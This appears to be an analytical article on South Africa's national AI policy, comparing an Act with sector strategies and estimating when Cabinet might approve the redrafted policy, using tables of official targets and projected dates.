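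An Act would almost certainly take longer. The bill that became POPIA reached Parliament in 2009, the President signed it in 2013, and organisations did not have to comply until July 2021. The Cybercrimes Act was faster, but most of it came into force more than four years after it was introduced as a bill in 2017. The next general election is due in 2029, and a bill that MPs have not passed by then lapses unless the new Assembly revives it. But policies can be slow too. TechCentral dates the start of work on South Africa's AI policy to 2020.

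An Act has the most legal force, but sector rules can also be binding. The Information Regulator's code of conduct for banks is binding under POPIA, and other regulators can attach conditions to licences. A sector strategy backed by such powers could bind companies sooner than the national plan would have, because the plan's main enforcer did not yet exist. The strategy is only advice if no regulator has those powers. In recruitment, for example, the Information Regulator can protect applicants' data, but no regulator licenses employers to hire people.

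The sector approach's main weakness is inconsistency. A company selling the same scoring program to a bank, an insurer and an employer could face three definitions of high risk and three sets of tests. Prosus complained about similar differences in rules across the more than 70 markets where it and Naspers operate, and companies would have as much reason to complain about differences within South Africa. The government could reduce the problem by putting one definition of high risk and a few minimum duties in the national guidelines. The forums that the department and Sangoni-Diko described could help regulators follow those guidelines, but neither forum includes a health regulator.

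The national plan would probably cost the state the most, because its seven new bodies would need staff, offices and systems. The April draft does not estimate that cost. An Act might cost much less if it relied on existing regulators, as Sangoni-Diko would presumably prefer. Sector strategies would spread the cost across many budgets, making it harder to see. The money could also be used elsewhere. In *An open letter to the President*, Oosthuizen (2026) urged Ramaphosa's AI task team to start with clean audits, working wastewater systems and digital identity before pursuing Silicon Valley ambitions. A government with problems in these areas should be slow to set up seven institutions at once.

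Skills may be the tightest limit on all of this. Malatsi told MPs that the government lacked the capability to lead policy on AI, and auditing a complex system takes rarer skills than writing a policy about it. The new bodies would compete for specialists with one another, with existing regulators and with companies that pay better. Sector regulators know their industries, but each would need somebody who understands AI. A shared technical team that any regulator could call on would make better use of scarce specialists. The April draft mentions shared audit infrastructure, and the proposed Safety Institute could host such a team, so the institute is the easiest of the seven bodies to defend.

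Sector strategies therefore look like the best starting point, if the guidelines set a common minimum and name a responsible regulator for each sector. They would still leave gaps that only an Act can fill, for example by requiring audits in sectors without a strong regulator and placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models. A short Act limited to those gaps would be easier to write than one covering all of AI, and would need fewer new officials.

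### Whether an Act must wait for the policy

The Constitution does not require Parliament to wait. Under section 73, a minister, a deputy minister, an Assembly committee or an individual MP can introduce a bill in the National Assembly. The portfolio committee could therefore begin without Malatsi. The main exception is that only the finance minister can introduce a bill that imposes a tax or levy, so the committee could not set up a levy for the insurance fund by itself.

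MPs have practical reasons to wait for at least a draft of the policy. The department has more staff than the committee to work out how a bill would affect existing laws, and the expert panel has spent months on the same questions. If the MPs' bill named one regulator and the redraft named another, companies would get conflicting signals. No party has a majority in the Assembly, so a committee bill would also need support from several parties, and ministers who felt bypassed could persuade their parties to vote against it.

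Those are reasons to finish the Act after the policy, but they don't justify delaying the start of work on it. Even if the committee began drafting in early 2027, Cabinet would probably have published the redraft long before MPs voted on a bill. Meanwhile, the committee could hold hearings on which uses of AI should count as high-risk, which the April draft left open and the guidelines will have to specify anyway.

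## How firm the March 2027 date is

In February 2026, the department expected to finish the policy by March 2027 at the latest. Cabinet is now unlikely to release even a draft to the public before that month, so MPs who want to see the redraft before they finish an AI Act have to plan around March 2027.

### The targets so far

| When | Who | Draft before Cabinet | Public comment | Finished policy |
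|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Mlindi Mashologu, deputy director-general | Late March 2026 | 60 days after that | In 2026/27, preferably by the middle of the year |
| 26 May 2026 | Morwane and Malatsi | By November 2026 | January 2027 | By 31 March 2027 |
| September 2026 | Malatsi | By 31 March 2027 | After Cabinet's approval | No date |
| Late October 2026 | Morwane | By March 2027 | Not before March 2027 | No date |

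Officials were optimistic about the timing even before the earliest entry in the table. In October 2025 Malatsi said that South Africa was getting closer to a finalised policy, ITWeb reported. When MPs pressed for more speed in February, Mashologu told them the department should be finalising the policy by the middle of the coming financial year, around the end of September 2026, according to Mzekandaba. The consultancy Ellipsis complained that month that the policy was likely only in 2027, and even that estimate now looks optimistic.

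Some readers may have thought in May that the policy was closer to being finished than it was. MyBroadband called the text due in January the "next and final draft" and wrote that Cabinet would give it "final approval". Reuters (2026) reported more clearly that the November step was approval before public release.

Malatsi still told MPs at that briefing that he wanted a "policy outcome" by the end of the financial year. Both Mzekandaba and The Citizen took this to mean a finished policy, but there was hardly time for one. If the department had published the redraft on Monday 4 January, the first working day of 2027, a 60-day comment period would have closed on 5 March. Officials would then have had 26 days to read the comments, revise the text and take it back through Cabinet, compared with the 294 days the department had allowed for the same work on the first draft.

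In September Malatsi kept the March 2027 date but changed what was due by then. Schutters reported that Malatsi was committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. Public comment comes after that, so the government could no longer finish the policy in 2026/27, though no official appears to have said so directly.

### The May plan and what happened

The department gave MPs a project plan at the May briefing. The Citizen's version listed months for most stages, and MyBroadband reported that the review and redrafting would end in October.

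| Month | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Panel's orientation | Cabinet approved the first draft's withdrawal on 5 June |
| July and August | Review of the withdrawn draft | The department moved towards guidelines and sector strategies in late July |
| August and September | Drafting | Malatsi moved the Cabinet target to March in September |
| October | End of the review process | The policy team was working towards a 30 November deadline |
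| November and December | Cabinet | The department was still redrafting in mid-November |
| January 2027 | Public comment | Not before March 2027 |

In May, the department expected the redraft to reach Cabinet in about six months. In late October, about five months later, it expected to need up to five more, so its estimate of the time remaining had fallen by about one month.

The department does not appear to have published a detailed explanation for the delay. In May, Malatsi had warned MPs of "various dependencies", naming Cabinet's procedures and the rules on how long a draft must be open for comment. Neither can have caused the delay, because the redraft had not reached either stage when he moved the target.

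One likely cause is that the department announced dates for Cabinet and public comment before the seven volunteers on the review panel had agreed to a schedule. The Citizen reported that Malatsi told MPs the panel would refine its terms of reference and settle a project plan at its first meeting.

The work may also have grown. Cabinet's request in June for national ethical standards, reported by SAnews, required more than correcting the reference list. The change of approach that van Rooyen described in late July came midway through the planned review. Officials who had expected to correct the April text would then have had to decide which of its seven new bodies to keep and how much to leave to the sectors. Of these causes, the change of approach probably added the most time, though only the department could confirm that.

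### What was due on 30 November

Morwane's October announcement came with a deadline of 30 November for the team preparing the policy, and van Rooyen described the team as racing to meet it. That date fell up to four months before the text was due at Cabinet. The team most likely had to deliver a complete draft, ready for the panel's final reading. But it may have had to deliver only a working version for Malatsi and the panel to comment on, in which case there is more drafting to come.

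As of 5 December, the department does not appear to have announced whether the team had delivered anything. News reports from November don't settle the question either. In *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, Patel (2026) wrote on 16 November that the country was still reviewing and redrafting the policy, as one would expect two weeks before a deadline. TechCentral reported that officials told MPs a week later that they had no mandate to brief them, which they could have said whether the draft was finished or only half done.

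### What is left before Cabinet

Once the team has a complete draft, the panel gives its final opinion and Malatsi decides what to change in response. The text may then need a new impact certificate and the agreement of the other directors-general before it goes to the economic cluster's ministers, a Cabinet committee and Cabinet. The department must also fit in any meetings it has promised outside groups but not yet held.

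The first draft took about seven weeks to go from certificate to Cabinet. At that pace, the redraft would need its certificate by about 10 February 2027 for Cabinet to decide on 31 March. That is ten weeks after the November deadline. The December holidays will take up about a month, and the panel's reading and any corrections could easily take another. If the team finishes on time, that leaves perhaps two weeks to spare.

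Cabinet usually meets on a Wednesday, and the last Wednesday in March 2027 is the 31st, two days after the Easter weekend. If ministers skip that week or run out of time, the decision moves into April.

The department's forecast for the first draft is some evidence in its favour. In February 2026 it expected Cabinet to consider the draft in March and the Gazette to publish it later that month, TechCentral reported. Cabinet considered it on 25 March and the Gazette published it on 10 April, so the forecast was wrong by no more than a few weeks. But when the department made that forecast, the text was complete and all the clusters had agreed to it. The May forecast, made before the panel had met, was wrong by months. The March 2027 target falls somewhere between the two, since the redraft was well advanced but unfinished when Morwane announced the target.

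A month before Cabinet considered the first draft, officials told MPs that the clusters had agreed to it. March 2027 will be hard to meet unless, by the end of February, officials can report similar agreement on the redraft or explain that it doesn't need the clusters' agreement again.

The department could also meet its target by sending the redraft to Cabinet in March, even if the public doesn't see it that month. The May plan allowed about two months between Cabinet and public comment, although the holidays probably accounted for some of that. If Cabinet gets the redraft in the last week of March, South Africans may not read it until late April or May. March is possible, but a later month looks at least as likely.

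### When a final policy could follow

No official has given a new date for the finished policy, but the intervals in the first draft's timetable allow a rough estimate. The estimate below is not a government forecast, and it assumes that Cabinet approves the redraft for comment on 31 March 2027.

1. The first draft took nine days to get from the special Cabinet sitting on 1 April 2026 to the Gazette. The redraft would appear on 9 April 2027.

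2. The public then had until 10 June, 61 days later, according to SAnews. Comments on the redraft would close on 9 June 2027.

3. Fasken expected the government to finalise the first draft by the end of the 2026/27 financial year, 294 days after comments closed. The same interval would put final approval on 29 March 2028.

If Cabinet approved the redraft on 1 March instead, the date would be 28 February 2028. Either way, the policy would arrive roughly a year later than the department planned in February 2026.

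The last interval matters most, because it makes up 294 of the 364 days. It is also the least certain, since it comes from a deadline for work that the department never did. Two other figures give an idea of the range:

| Days from the end of comments to Cabinet's approval | Where the figure comes from | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Mashologu's hope of finishing by the middle of 2026/27 | 29 September 2027 |
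| 294 | The original deadline at the end of 2026/27 | 29 March 2028 |
| 488 | The time from the end of comments on the 2024 framework to Cabinet's approval of the April draft | 9 October 2028 |

Only the slowest of these is based on the department's own record. Engineering News reported that comments on the framework were due by 29 November 2024, and Cabinet's special sitting was about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. The comparison is harsh, because officials had to turn a framework into a full policy, whereas after the next comment period they should only have to revise one. Late 2027 or early 2028 is more plausible than October 2028, but the department's record gives little reason to count on September 2027.

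The government could bring the final date forward by almost four weeks by repeating the 35-day comment period it used for the 2024 framework, but readers would have less time to find mistakes. Settling the main disagreements before publication would be a better way to save time, because fewer of them would come up in the comments. A shorter policy with common guidelines and few new institutions would also help, because companies and regulators would have less to object to and the department would have fewer costs to justify.

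Other things could push the date back. Article One asked for more time to comment on the first draft, and somebody will probably ask again if the redraft differs much from the April text. A clash with the Presidency's action plan could also force late changes, since the plan is due in February, when the redraft should be going through its last checks. The MPs' interest in an AI Act, which Whitehead reported in November, might push ministers to publish sooner or persuade them to wait until they know what the Act would cover. Another invented reference would probably cause a longer delay than any of these.

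A final policy in March 2028 would also disrupt the department's plan to have regulations and guidelines ready by 2027/28. If Cabinet adopted the policy two days before that year ended, officials could meet the schedule only by writing the regulations while the policy was still a draft. Otherwise the regulations would be delayed until 2028/29 or later, close to the general election due in 2029.
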